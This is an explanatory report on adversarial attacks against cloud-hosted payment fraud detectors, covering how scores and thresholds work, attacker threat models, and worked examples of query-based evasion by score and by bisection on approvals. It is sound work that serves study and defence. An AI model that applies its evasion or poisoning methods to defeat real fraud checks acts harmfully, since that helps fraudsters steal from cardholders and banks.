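# Adversarial attacks on cloud-hosted fraud-detection models and the defences against them

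## How a cloud fraud-detection service scores a payment

Payment fraud detection means deciding, usually within a fraction of a second, whether a payment is genuine. The fraud may be a purchase on a stolen card, a transfer from a hijacked account, or a transfer that a scammer has persuaded the account's owner to make. Banks and merchants handle too many payments for people to check, so they leave most decisions to a fraud detector, which combines a machine-learning model, hand-written rules and a threshold. The model gives each payment a score, with higher scores meaning fraud is more likely. If the score is above the threshold, the detector declines the payment or sends it to review. Many of these models run in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google. The payment system reaches them through an API (application programming interface), a fixed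 format for exchanging requests and answers between programs.

*Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, by the British bank Monzo, describes a cycle in which the bank blocks one kind of scam, fraudsters move to another, and the bank has to start again. Fraudsters can also adapt in ways that target the model itself. How much they can do so depends on what goes into a score and what happens to the payment afterwards.

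### One payment, from request to retraining

Amazon Fraud Detector is a useful example because its public documentation covers the whole scoring process. AWS closed the service to new customers on 7 November 2025 (*Amazon Fraud Detector availability change*) but was still updating the developer documentation in September 2026.

When a shopper presses "pay" in an online shop that uses the service, the shop's payment system sends a request in the format described in AWS's *GetEventPrediction*. The request contains identifiers for the payment and the customer, a timestamp, and raw fields such as the email address, IP address, billing address, product category and price. If a field is missing, the model fills the gap with a typical value (the mean or median, for a number).

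The raw fields are hard to interpret without context, since a price of 400 euros is ordinary for one customer and unusual for another. The service therefore stores past payments and computes aggregated features, which are model inputs that summarise those payments. AWS's *Detect online transaction fraud with new Amazon Fraud Detector features* gives as examples the first and last time a customer bought something and the number of purchases so far. The model combines the raw fields and the aggregated features into a score from 0 to 1000.

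AWS ties that score to the false positive rate, the share of genuine payments that the detector wrongly flags. According to AWS's *Model scores*, a score of 600 means an estimated false positive rate of 10%, 900 means 2% and 950 means 1%. A shop that declines every payment that scores 950 or higher should therefore expect to turn away about one genuine payment in a hundred.

Rules turn the score into a decision. In AWS's worked example, the shop declines payments that score 950 or more, adds friction (such as an extra check) to those from 855 up to 950, and approves the rest. The service returns the score and the rule's outcome to the shop's system, which acts on them and controls what the shopper sees.

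Nobody knows yet whether the decision was right, so the service stores the payment without a label marking it as fraudulent or legitimate. The information needed to label it may take weeks to arrive. A cardholder may dispute an unfamiliar charge on a statement, which can lead to a chargeback (the card issuer reverses the payment), or an investigator may look into the case. The shop then updates the stored payment's label. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector now supports event datasets* (2021) presented this step as closing the feedback loop from fraud investigations.

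The shop decides when to retrain the model and picks a range of dates for the training data. AWS suggests leaving out payments still inside the chargeback window, because their outcome is uncertain. It also advises ignoring unlabelled payments unless the shop is sure whether they were fraudulent. Training needs at least 10,000 records, 400 of them fraudulent, and takes about an hour, during which the service fits several models and keeps the best. Once the shop puts the new version into use, a slightly different model scores the next payment.

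A bank's own detector usually has more layers. *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an open textbook from a Brussels university group that works with the payments company Worldline, describes five. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status. Simple blocking rules then stop the most obvious cases. Payments that pass are authorised before scoring rules and the learned model examine them, so the bank can still block the card shortly after a payment goes through. Finally, human investigators phone cardholders about suspicious payments and send their verdicts back as labels.

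Investigators can check only a few alerts a day. Their labels come quickly, but mostly cover payments that already looked suspicious and other recent payments on the same cards. A fraud that raised no alert isn't labelled until the victim notices it.

### What the payer sets, and what comes from history

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* computes aggregated features over windows of 1, 7 and 30 days, each including the current payment. Ana, an invented customer, made five payments in the past month, all at noon: €40 on day 3, €25 on day 12, €60 on day 20, €35 on day 26 and €40 on day 28. At noon on day 30, someone uses her card for €400 at an online electronics shop. The last column of the table gives the same inputs for a €40 payment.

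| Model input | Calculation | Payment of €400 | Payment of €40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The payment itself | €400 | €40 |
| Number of payments, 7 days | Days 26, 28 and 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Average amount, 7 days | (35 + 40 + new payment) / 3 | €158.33 | €38.33 |
| Average amount, 30 days | (200 + new payment) / 6 | €100 | €40 |
| Shop's recent fraud rate | 5 frauds / 200 payments | 2.5% | 2.5% |

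Whoever holds the card sets the amount directly but only partly controls the averages, because the five earlier payments, totalling €200, pull the 30-day figure down whatever happens today. Further payments can raise the count of past payments, but only time can lower it. The €400 payment will also stay in Ana's 30-day average for the next month and affect the score of everything she buys in that time.

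The payer can choose another shop but cannot influence this shop's fraud rate, and normally cannot find out what it is. The Handbook also shifts the window for this rate back by a week, as a first approximation to the time that labels take to arrive. The 5 frauds and 200 payments in the table therefore come from the period between 14 and 7 days before Ana's payment, so the rate does not yet reflect a wave of fraud that began at the shop the day before she paid.

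*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) treats this dependence on history as one of the main differences between fraud detection and image recognition, where most research on fooling models began. Someone who alters an image can change the model's input directly, but a fraudster can change only the payment, which produces different inputs on different cards because their histories differ.

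Some features are also more up to date than others. Monzo computes a few at the moment of payment (such as the payment reference), updates others in the background (such as the day's spending so far), and refreshes slow ones only periodically (such as a year's total). The periodically refreshed features can miss account activity from earlier the same day.

### The main types of model

Most of the models that turn these inputs into a score are built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs to estimate how likely fraud is. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* shows a very small one, trained on a week of Belgian online card payments from 2018. In its main fraud pattern, more than 7.5% of recent payments at the merchant were fraudulent and the customer had made more than 13 payments in the past day. The pattern makes sense, since people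 who get hold of a card tend to use it as often as they can before the bank stops it.

One tree is crude, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages their answers. Boosting adds trees one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted trees. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final number separates fraud from genuine payments. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* rated random forests and boosting as the best performers and neural networks as a promising direction. Monzo wrote later, in 2025, that it was moving from many small, specialised models to shared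 neural networks that learn several related fraud problems at once.

Simple methods can still perform well. On the Belgian data, which had about 400,000 payments and 1,000 frauds a day, XGBoost came first on two of three measures. Logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability, came first on the third, the number of compromised cards among the 100 ranked most suspicious each day. It found only 15, so the other 85 were false alarms, though random selection would have found fewer than one compromised card. None of the models had been tuned, so their ranking is weak evidence about a production system.

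### Why accuracy is useless when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a fraud-detection model because fraud is rare. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* shows this with a dummy model that calls every payment genuine. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the dummy is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud.

An example shows which measures help. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 payments are frauds. The detector catches 90% of the frauds, which is its recall, and has a false positive rate of 5%.

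- Frauds caught: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Precision, the share of flagged payments that really are fraud: 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About 17 of every 20 alarms concern an honest customer, even though the detector's recall and false positive rate both sound respectable. Its accuracy is 94.95%, lower than the 99% scored by the dummy, which would let all 100 frauds through. Precision falls as fraud gets rarer. At Monzo's rate of 1 fraud in 10,000 payments, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%, or about 550 false alarms for each fraud caught.

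Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fraud through, so the best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* puts the tolerable false positive rate at around 0.1% when a person has to check each alarm, because investigators can check only about one payment in a thousand. The rate can be higher when the response is milder. Google Cloud's *Protect payment transactions with Transaction defense* suggests a threshold with a false positive rate of up to 5% for asking the customer to verify the payment, and up to 0.1% for rejecting it.

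Researchers often want to compare models without committing to a threshold. One common summary, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Its weakness is that it gives weight to the whole range of false positive rates, nearly all of which no bank could live with. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, suits rare events better. The Handbook computes it as average precision:

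AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold, going from the highest score down. The Handbook's example has ten payments. The two frauds score 0.9 and 0.35, and two of the eight genuine payments score 0.45 and 0.4. Catching the first fraud brings recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1. Catching the second brings recall to 1, but by then the detector has flagged four payments, so precision is 0.5. Average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The area under the ROC curve is 0.875, which makes the detector look better.

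A model that guesses at random gets an average precision equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.2 in this example and 0.01 for the 10,000 payments. A PR-AUC therefore means little unless the fraud rate in the test data is known. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the Handbook's simulated payments, a full-grown decision tree scored higher than a tiny one on area under the ROC curve (0.788 against 0.763) but lower on average precision (0.309 against 0.496).

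### Who runs the model

Banks and merchants can get a fraud-detection model from the cloud in roughly three ways. They can send payments to a managed fraud API, host their own model on a general cloud platform, or use a vendor's model trained on many clients' payments. These categories overlap somewhat.

| | Who calls the model | What comes back | Who controls the training data | Who sets the threshold | Who retrains |
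|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fraud Detector | The customer's payment system | Score of 0–1000 and rule outcomes | The customer, in storage at AWS | The customer | AWS, when the customer asks |
| Google Transaction defense | The merchant's server | Risk score and reasons | Google | The merchant | Google |
| Model hosted by the bank | The bank's payment system | Whatever the bank designs | The bank | The bank | The bank |
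| Stripe Radar | Stripe, as it processes the payment | Score of 0–99, risk level and outcome | Stripe | Stripe by default; the merchant can adjust | Stripe |

Google's Transaction defense is a managed API that is still available. The merchant's server sends the payment details and receives a risk score, sometimes with a reason such as an unusually high rate of transactions. The merchant decides how to act on the score and is responsible for that decision. Roy (2026), in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet*, describes the model behind the wider service as an ensemble (several models whose scores feed one decision) of neural networks, trees and logistic regression. Google updates the ensemble continuously, sometimes within weeks, and customers do not see the changes. A calibration step after the ensemble keeps the meaning of a given score stable, so a merchant's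 threshold keeps producing about the same false positive rate. Customers can send Google their own assessment of a session, which Google treats as noisy evidence rather than a firm label.

A bank that hosts its own model has more control but also more work. Capitec's *Stopping fraud before it happens* describes how the South African bank scores payments in real time with its own software on AWS databases and SageMaker, Amazon's general platform for building and running models. Monzo also built its own system, in which detectors estimate only whether fraud is happening, separate rules propose responses, and a final rule chooses one, such as a warning screen or a full investigation. Monzo records the inputs and outputs of every run and can test a new rule on past payments before releasing it. AWS now recommends that people looking to replace Fraud Detector train their own model with the open-source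 library AutoGluon and run it on SageMaker.

Stripe, a company that processes payments for online businesses, offers the third kind. Its Radar service scores a payment as part of processing it, so the merchant makes no separate call. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the model uses hundreds of risk factors drawn from across its network of businesses. This helps a small shop with a handful of frauds a year, far too few to train a model on, because it benefits from data on frauds committed elsewhere. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes newer controls, with separate models, that let a merchant favour protection or revenue, and an automatic control that blocks more payments while an account is under attack.

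Merchants give Stripe's model feedback by reporting fraudulent payments when they refund them. But a payment that Radar blocks can never lead to a dispute, so nobody can learn from disputes whether the block was right. This may be part of why Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments, which it says it does to measure its models and gather data for later ones.

In an evasion attack, the attacker targets the scoring step by shaping a fraudulent payment so that the trained model accepts it. Poisoning targets the retraining step. The attacker gets data into the training set that makes the next version of the model err in the attacker's favour.

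## What an attacker can see, know and change

How much an attacker can do to a fraud detector depends on their access to it. Someone paying with a stolen card learns only whether the payment went through. Someone who can call the scoring API gets a score for every request, and a bank employee may be able to inspect the model itself. Much of the research on fooling machine-learning models assumes that the attacker has free, unlimited queries. That assumption fits the small group of people with API access to a fraud detector, but rarely the person at the checkout.

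### Payers, API callers and insiders

The payer is the ordinary fraudster, with a stolen card or a hijacked account. They fill in a checkout form or transfer screen and see an approval, a decline or an extra check. The model's fraud score goes only to the merchant's or bank's own system.

Even an approval or decline is hard for an attacker to interpret. A decline may not have involved the learned model, and an approval may come before the model has run. Lunghi and colleagues add that investigators may review a suspicious payment only later, so a fraudster can't treat an approval as proof that the card will keep working.

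Someone who can call the API is much better placed. This could be a thief with a shop's API credentials, a dishonest merchant, or a client who buys from the same vendor as the intended victim. They see the score and sometimes the reasons for it. They can also set raw fields, such as the IP address, that a payer could change only with some effort. A merchant can usually also report which payments were fraudulent, and so influence the labels.

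What an API caller can learn depends on whether merchants share the model. Each shop using Amazon Fraud Detector trained a model on its own payments, so a dishonest shop could learn little about any detector but its own. Scores from Stripe's shared model give a merchant some information about how it treats payments at other merchants, but the merchant has to put real payments through to see any scores. Someone using stolen API credentials could be noticed, because their calls would appear in the shop's records without matching any orders.

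An insider can see the most. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2020 study by Carminati, Santini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, gives the example of an intern who has collected everything about the bank's detector. The insider need not commit the fraud. US Homeland Security Investigations warns in its Cornerstone bulletin that a disgruntled employee could tell fraudsters which attributes trigger alerts, and this is far more than they could learn from the checkout.

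The difference between payers and API callers is easy to miss in the general literature. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates query access with a cloud-hosted model, where the attacker submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores. Fraud APIs work the same way, except that the bank or merchant submits the inputs.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise the same assumption more broadly in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In all four, the attacker could query a model without limit, either because its interface was open by design or because the attacker had a local copy. They argue that published attacks tend to assume this stage will succeed, although a defender who monitors the interface could disrupt it.

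### Goals and knowledge

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carminati and colleagues distinguish three kinds of goal:

- Integrity: the detector gives wrong answers that suit the attacker, such as accepting a fraudulent transfer.
- Availability: the detector stops being useful to the bank and its customers, for instance because it produces a flood of false alarms.
- Confidentiality: the attacker learns something private, such as customers' payments or the model's parameters.

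Fraudsters mostly want money, so attacks on the model's integrity matter most to them. Stealing the model's parameters could still help, because they could then test payments in private.

For knowledge, the Milan group uses a list of separate items instead of a single scale. Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 study of poisoning, write it as a tuple:

θ = (F, A, w, D, U, P)

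Each letter stands for one thing the attacker may know fully, partly or not at all. The three standard settings differ in how much the attacker knows about each, as follows.

| Item | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: the model's features | Full | Full | None |
| A: the learning algorithm | Full | None | None |
| w: its parameters and settings | Full | None | None |
| D: the training data | Full | None | None |
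| U: the victims' past transactions | Full | Partial | Partial |
| P: the update policy, or how often the bank retrains | Full | Full | None |

The last two items are specific to this line of work. U is included because an attacker needs some of the victim's history to predict a score. P matters for poisoning because a corrupted record has no effect until the bank retrains the model. The 2020 study did not include P, but it had a fourth setting, "black-box with data", in which the attacker has the bank's actual training data but knows nothing about the model.

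White-box attackers are rare. Both studies include them to find the worst case, which gives an upper limit on the damage.

The black-box column may mislead, because its attacker still knows part of U. Carminati and colleagues assume the attacker has a month of each victim's transactions, which in their data averaged 18 payments among customers who made more than five a month. The attacker also has a set of real bank transfers from another source, such as an old leak, to train a substitute model. Paladini and colleagues concede that such a dataset is hard to get because banks don't publish this data. NIST's black-box attacker has neither the history nor the dataset but may have query access to the model. So an attack that "works in the black-box setting" could need a stolen bank dataset in one paper and thousands of free queries in another, and a thief with one stolen card has neither.

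### Controllable, known and unknown features

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, start from the payment instead. They split its features into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The attacker controls x_c, knows x_k without being able to change it, and does not know x_u. In the case of the €400 payment on Ana's card from the previous section, the groups look like this:

- x_c: the amount, the shop and the time of the payment
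- x_k: the card number and the card's brand
- x_u: Ana's earlier payments and the shop's recent fraud rate

Aggregated features mix the groups. If the thief spends an amount a, Ana's seven-day average becomes (75 + a) / 3, where €75 is the total of her two earlier payments that week. A payment of €400 makes the average €158.33. On a card with two earlier payments totalling €900 that week, the same payment would make it €433.33. The thief may know that the detector uses a seven-day average without knowing its value. *FRAUD-RLA* treats these as separate kinds of knowledge, because an attacker can look up the usual ways of building features but has to obtain each card's history individually.

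The attack then runs in rounds. The fraudster sees x_k, chooses x_c and submits the payment. The detector f combines hand-written rules f_r with a learned model f_d:

f(x) = 0 if f_r(x) = 0 and f_d(x) = 0; otherwise f(x) = 1

A result of 0 accepts the payment, while 1 blocks both the payment and the card. The values of x_k and x_u generally change from one payment to the next. Each round therefore tells the fraudster only whether one payment was accepted, and they know only some of that payment's features. If it is refused, they don't learn whether the rules or the model caused the refusal.

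Lunghi and colleagues criticise the Milan threat model for requiring malware on the victim's device, which is much harder to arrange than stealing or cloning a card. They also point out that many detectors use features computed for each payment terminal, so the attacker would need data from the terminal too. They add that most card fraudsters don't seem to adapt their first fraud to the cardholder's habits.

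The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of fraud in mind. The Milan studies concern transfers from online bank accounts. A fraudster who has logged in to an account can often read its past transactions, which moves much of the victim's history from x_u to x_k. A stolen card number usually doesn't give the fraudster access to that history. A bank that handles both transfers and card payments needs both threat models.

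### Why attacks on images carry over badly

Most attack methods come from image recognition, where the attacker usually alters a given picture and must keep it looking the same to a person. Researchers often write this limit as ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning that the altered picture x′ may differ from the original x by at most a small amount ε.

A fraudulent payment doesn't need to look natural to a human, because there is no original for it to resemble and investigators look at very few payments. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that getting past the automatic checks is enough. However, Paladini and colleagues describe work by Cartella and colleagues that measured how far altered transactions strayed from the originals, so that they would look regular to a human operator. For card payments, the need to make a profit probably limits a fraudster more than the need to look regular. A payment small enough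 to escape every detector would hardly be worth making.

A fraudster also loses more from failed attempts than an image attacker, who can test many versions of a picture before using one that works. Each test payment is itself an attempted fraud. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is a small number for a program with free access to an image model. Suppose a payment attack needed 500 queries and one in five got a card blocked. The fraudster would lose 100 cards before making the intended payment. Limits on how often a card can be used would slow the attack, and the bank might retrain the model before the attack finished.

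This obstacle is smaller for a fraudster with more cards. Lunghi and colleagues observed in 2023 that a fraudster with unlimited cards could use each one once and finish before the model changed. They did not say how many cards would make the threat realistic.

Finally, a fraudster cannot directly change many of a model's inputs, such as aggregated features. Standard attack algorithms adjust inputs directly, and Carminati and colleagues point out that the adjusted inputs may not correspond to any possible payment. For example, after the €400 purchase, Ana's seven-day figures are 3 payments, a total of €475 and an average of €158.33. An algorithm that lowered the average to €50 without changing the count or total would produce numbers that no payment could create.

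These obstacles may explain why there is so little research. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that the research community has largely ignored card fraud detection, despite its economic importance.

### Where these attackers fit in NIST's taxonomy

NIST classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion happens after deployment and violates integrity, while poisoning happens during training and can violate integrity or availability. NIST uses "privacy compromise" for what the Milan group calls a breach of confidentiality. The term covers extracting the model as well as its training data.

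The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of the test data, query access, control of the training data, a limit on control of the labels, control of the model, and control of the source code. (The limit on labels is really a restriction on the attacker, though NIST lists it with the rest.)

A payer controls a small part of the test data, x_c, and has poor query access. They also have slight control of the training data, because a payment that the bank accepts may end up in the next training set, but they don't choose its label. NIST calls an attack under that restriction clean-label poisoning. The name is slightly confusing here, because the bank may well mislabel an undetected fraud as genuine.

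An API caller can legitimately query the model, and a merchant who reports fraud also has some influence over labels. An insider may be able to alter the model or its code.

NIST also divides black-box evasion by the type of answer the attacker receives. Score-based methods use the model's confidence, while decision-based methods use only the final label. Attackers who can call the model's API can use either kind, but those who can only make payments are limited to decision-based methods.

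In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort 17 types of attack on AI in finance into three stages: training and updating, deployment, and later operation and monitoring. They stress that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. This is true of the payer, who submits a payment without breaking into anything on the model's side.

### What has happened on live systems

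Card testing is the most obvious way fraudsters use payments to get information. Someone with a batch of stolen card numbers makes a burst of small payments to find out which cards still work. They may have no interest in the model, but the approvals and declines could also teach them something about the detector. Each small payment attracts little suspicion, but the burst is easier to spot because it raises the count of recent payments at the merchant.

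There are few public figures on card testing. Finance FDE Notes' *AI and Fraud in Payments*, an unsigned set of industry notes, reports that a new Stripe model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large users from 59% to 97%. If that is right, the earlier system missed about two-fifths of these attacks.

The cost of a failed attempt may also matter less in card testing, because people who test cards in bulk expect many of them to fail. But the supply of stolen cards may be tightening. Mastercard (2026), summarising a report by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future, put the number of stolen card records for sale in 2025 at almost 20% below the year before. According to the same report, attacks are growing in sophistication and scale, so criminals may be getting more out of each card.

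Operators and officials describe deliberate probing. Cornerstone reports that fraudsters vary the timing and amount of transactions to learn what avoids detection, but its concrete example concerns identity checks. The identity-verification company AU10TIX found fraudsters submitting slightly different versions of a synthetic identity to see which passed, then reusing the successful ones across several platforms. These "repeaters" targeted banks and crypto platforms, among others, and benefited from checks that treated each application as a separate event. A detector that scores payments one by one might miss a series of probes in the same way.

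There appears to be no confirmed public case of criminals using a research-style evasion attack against a model that scores payments. The closest cases involve face recognition. According to NIST, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of someone else to try to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

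Eykholt and colleagues describe a 2018 case in China in which two fraudsters fed deepfake images to a tax system's face-recognition check and then issued fake invoices through a shell company. This counts as evading an AI system for money, but Eykholt and colleagues call it closer to brute force.

The evidence on poisoning is weaker still, with no publicly known case of anyone deliberately poisoning a fraud model. For their 2025 paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris looked for real-world attacks of all kinds, mainly in MITRE ATLAS. They looked specifically for black-box and grey-box poisoning but found no cases against any model. However, they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce racist messages.

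The lack of cases is some evidence that poisoning is rare, but not very strong evidence, because banks share little about their detectors and a successful attack might look like a run of ordinary missed frauds. Poisoning could plausibly be rare because it is hard to do. Lunghi and colleagues think that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough payments to affect a model trained on the enormous number a bank processes. They add that retraining may make this easier, because it can give recent payments disproportionate weight.

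### Simple tricks or cheap agents?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need models that resist adversarial attacks, because real attackers usually have an easier way to attack. They rate evasion by black-box and grey-box attackers as realistic, and poisoning as unrealistic or impractical in every setting. They base these ratings largely on their own judgement.

What is known about real attackers suggests that they mostly use simple methods to evade detection. In a study that NIST cites, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in research papers.

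Payment fraudsters may find it easier to bypass the detector than to fool it. They can persuade the account's owner to make the transfer, or move to a less secure payment method. Simeon Miles, a manager at the payment-security company G+D Netcetera, believes that stronger authentication for card payments pushed fraudsters towards instant payments (Payment Expert, 2026).

The argument against worrying about poisoning applies less well to fraud detection. Raff and colleagues mostly consider tampering with data a company has already collected, and they recommend cryptographic signatures to reveal any changes. But anyone who can make a payment can try to get a fraudulent one accepted by the bank and recorded as genuine. A signature would not help in that case, because nobody would have altered the record.

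They also give a break-even calculation for choosing a resistant model, and it is a useful way to see what would have to change. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of all predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the resistant model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

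z = p × A

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the resistant model is worth having if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Fraud is much rarer than that. At Monzo's rate of 1 fraud in 10,000 payments, attacks would make up at most 0.01% of predictions, even if every fraud were a deliberate attack on the model. The acceptable loss would then be one extra error in roughly 10,500 payments.

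But some errors do more harm than others, as the paper acknowledges. If missing an attack were 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy at Monzo's fraud rate would rise to about 8.6 percentage points. The acceptable loss for a bank depends heavily on how it weighs a stolen transfer against the inconvenience of a false alarm, and accuracy is a crude measure of either.

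Cheap AI agents could raise p by making detectors easier to probe. In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), a Visa representative says that fraudsters can refine their tactics in near real time. SEON, a fraud-prevention vendor, forecasts in SecurityBrief UK that AI systems will probe banks' and merchants' defences, identify thresholds and adapt. Kroll, a consultancy, says in *The Fraud Angle* that criminals already use machine learning to find out what triggers an alert and then stay just below the limit.

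None of these accounts gives a case of an agent finding a fraud model's threshold, and most come from companies that sell protection. It would still be unwise to dismiss them, because current agents can easily vary a payment, record the result and try again.

An AI agent can save a fraudster hours of work, but each failed attempt on a stolen card may still make the card unusable. Accounts are easier to replace, because AI also helps to produce the fake documents and faces needed to open them. Cheap agents therefore seem most likely to change the economics of fraud that uses new accounts, which is also where AU10TIX found its repeaters.

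The law firm Hogan Lovells expects payments by AI agents to make bot abuse cheaper and harder to tell from genuine demand, particularly if the agents use ordinary browsers and plausible customer accounts. Once honest customers also use agents to shop, automated behaviour at the checkout will be a weaker sign of fraud.

The table compares different attackers across the main attack routes. Because public cases are lacking, the entries for API callers and insiders are judgements about what their access would allow.

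| Attacker | Evasion by repeated queries | Evasion through a substitute model | Poisoning through undetected fraud | Poisoning through false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer with stolen cards | Possible but costly: yes-or-no answers, and failures can cost cards | Difficult: needs payment data from elsewhere | Possible in principle, but one payer adds few records | Indirect at most, through false disputes |
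| Payer inside a hijacked account | A block may end access to the account | More practical, because the account's history is visible; still needs a bank dataset | Possible while the fraud goes unnoticed | The bank assigns the labels |
| Thief with API credentials | Strong: sees scores until someone notices the calls | Strong: can collect scores to train an imitation | Depends on whether the service stores the queries for training | Possible if the credentials also allow label updates |
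| Dishonest merchant or fellow client | Strong if the intended victim relies on the same model | Strong for a shared model, weak for separate ones | Possible where the vendor trains on many clients' payments | Possible through false fraud reports, which the vendor may discount |
| Insider | Seldom necessary, since the insider may be able to read the model | Unnecessary with a copy of the model; useful with partial knowledge | Can time the fraud to suit the retraining schedule | Most direct, if the job includes access to labels |

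## Evasion by repeated queries

Each time a fraud detector accepts or rejects a payment, the payer learns a little about which payments it accepts. An attacker who collects enough answers can alter a rejected fraudulent payment step by step until the detector accepts it. Researchers call this a query-based attack. The attacker needs neither a copy of the model nor its training data.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models whose input is a row of named fields, as a payment is. Like NIST, they distinguish score-based from decision-based attacks. A model with two invented features shows how each works. Call the features a and b, let each run from 0 to 10, and give them no meaning. The score is

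s(a, b) = 0.08a + 0.04b

and the detector rejects any input that scores above 0.60. The attacker starts at a = 8 and b = 6, which scores 0.88.

### Searching with scores

An attacker who sees scores tries to push the score down to the threshold:

minimise s(x′) − τ, subject to x′ ∈ V and at most Q queries

Here x′ is the altered input, τ is the threshold, V is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, and Q is the query budget. The attack succeeds once the difference reaches zero and fails if the budget runs out first. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, sets up the problem in much the same way but also limits how far the attacker may change the image.

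The attacker doesn't know the formula for s, so they estimate its slope by trial. Lowering a by 1 reduces the score from 0.88 to 0.80, while lowering b by 1 reduces it to 0.84. Feature a therefore matters twice as much as b, and the shortest way to the threshold lowers a twice as fast. The score has to fall by 0.28, so the attacker lowers a to 5.2 and b to 4.6. That input scores exactly 0.60 and passes. The search took four queries, including one to score the original input.

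Real models are harder to search because the slope of the score changes from one input to another, so the attacker has to keep measuring it. With 50 features, testing each one separately takes 50 queries per step. In models built from decision trees, the score stays flat over a range of inputs and then jumps, so a small test change may have no effect. Many attacks try random changes instead of measuring slopes, and keep any that lower the score.

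According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), score-based attacks are generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against. The example suggests why, since the detector rejected both test inputs but the attacker could still tell from the scores of 0.80 and 0.84 which change helped more.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Someone who sees only approvals and declines can't measure a slope from the original input, because small changes to it all produce the same answer. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an input that the detector accepts and work back towards the one the attacker wanted:

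minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = 0 and x′ ∈ V

The function d measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and f(x′) = 0 means that the detector accepts x′.

Suppose the attacker already knows that the input a = 2, b = 8 passes. Somewhere on the straight line from there to the original input, the answer changes from accept to reject. The attacker can find that point by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining stretch.

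| Query | a | b | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.68 | Reject |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0.58 | Accept |
| 3 | 4.25 | 7.25 | 0.63 | Reject |
| 4 | 3.875 | 7.375 | 0.605 | Reject |

The best accepted input so far, a = 3.5 and b = 7.5, is 4.7 from the original, while the score-based search found one 3.1 away. To get closer, the attacker has to test points around the boundary to find its direction, move along it and bisect again.

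Published attacks differ mainly in how they search for an input that the model accepts and that is close to the original. Boundary Attack changes the input in small random steps, keeping those that bring it closer to the original while the model still accepts it. HopSkipJump tests many points around one spot on the decision boundary and uses the model's answers to estimate a good direction to move in. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes to images reliably, and that later methods reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

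Neither kind of search can succeed if changing the features the attacker controls can't bring the score below the threshold. If a is fixed at 8, it contributes 0.64 to the score, which is already over the threshold, so no value of b will get the input accepted, however many queries the attacker makes. Aggregated features limit a payer in the same way.

### Adapting image attacks to fraud data

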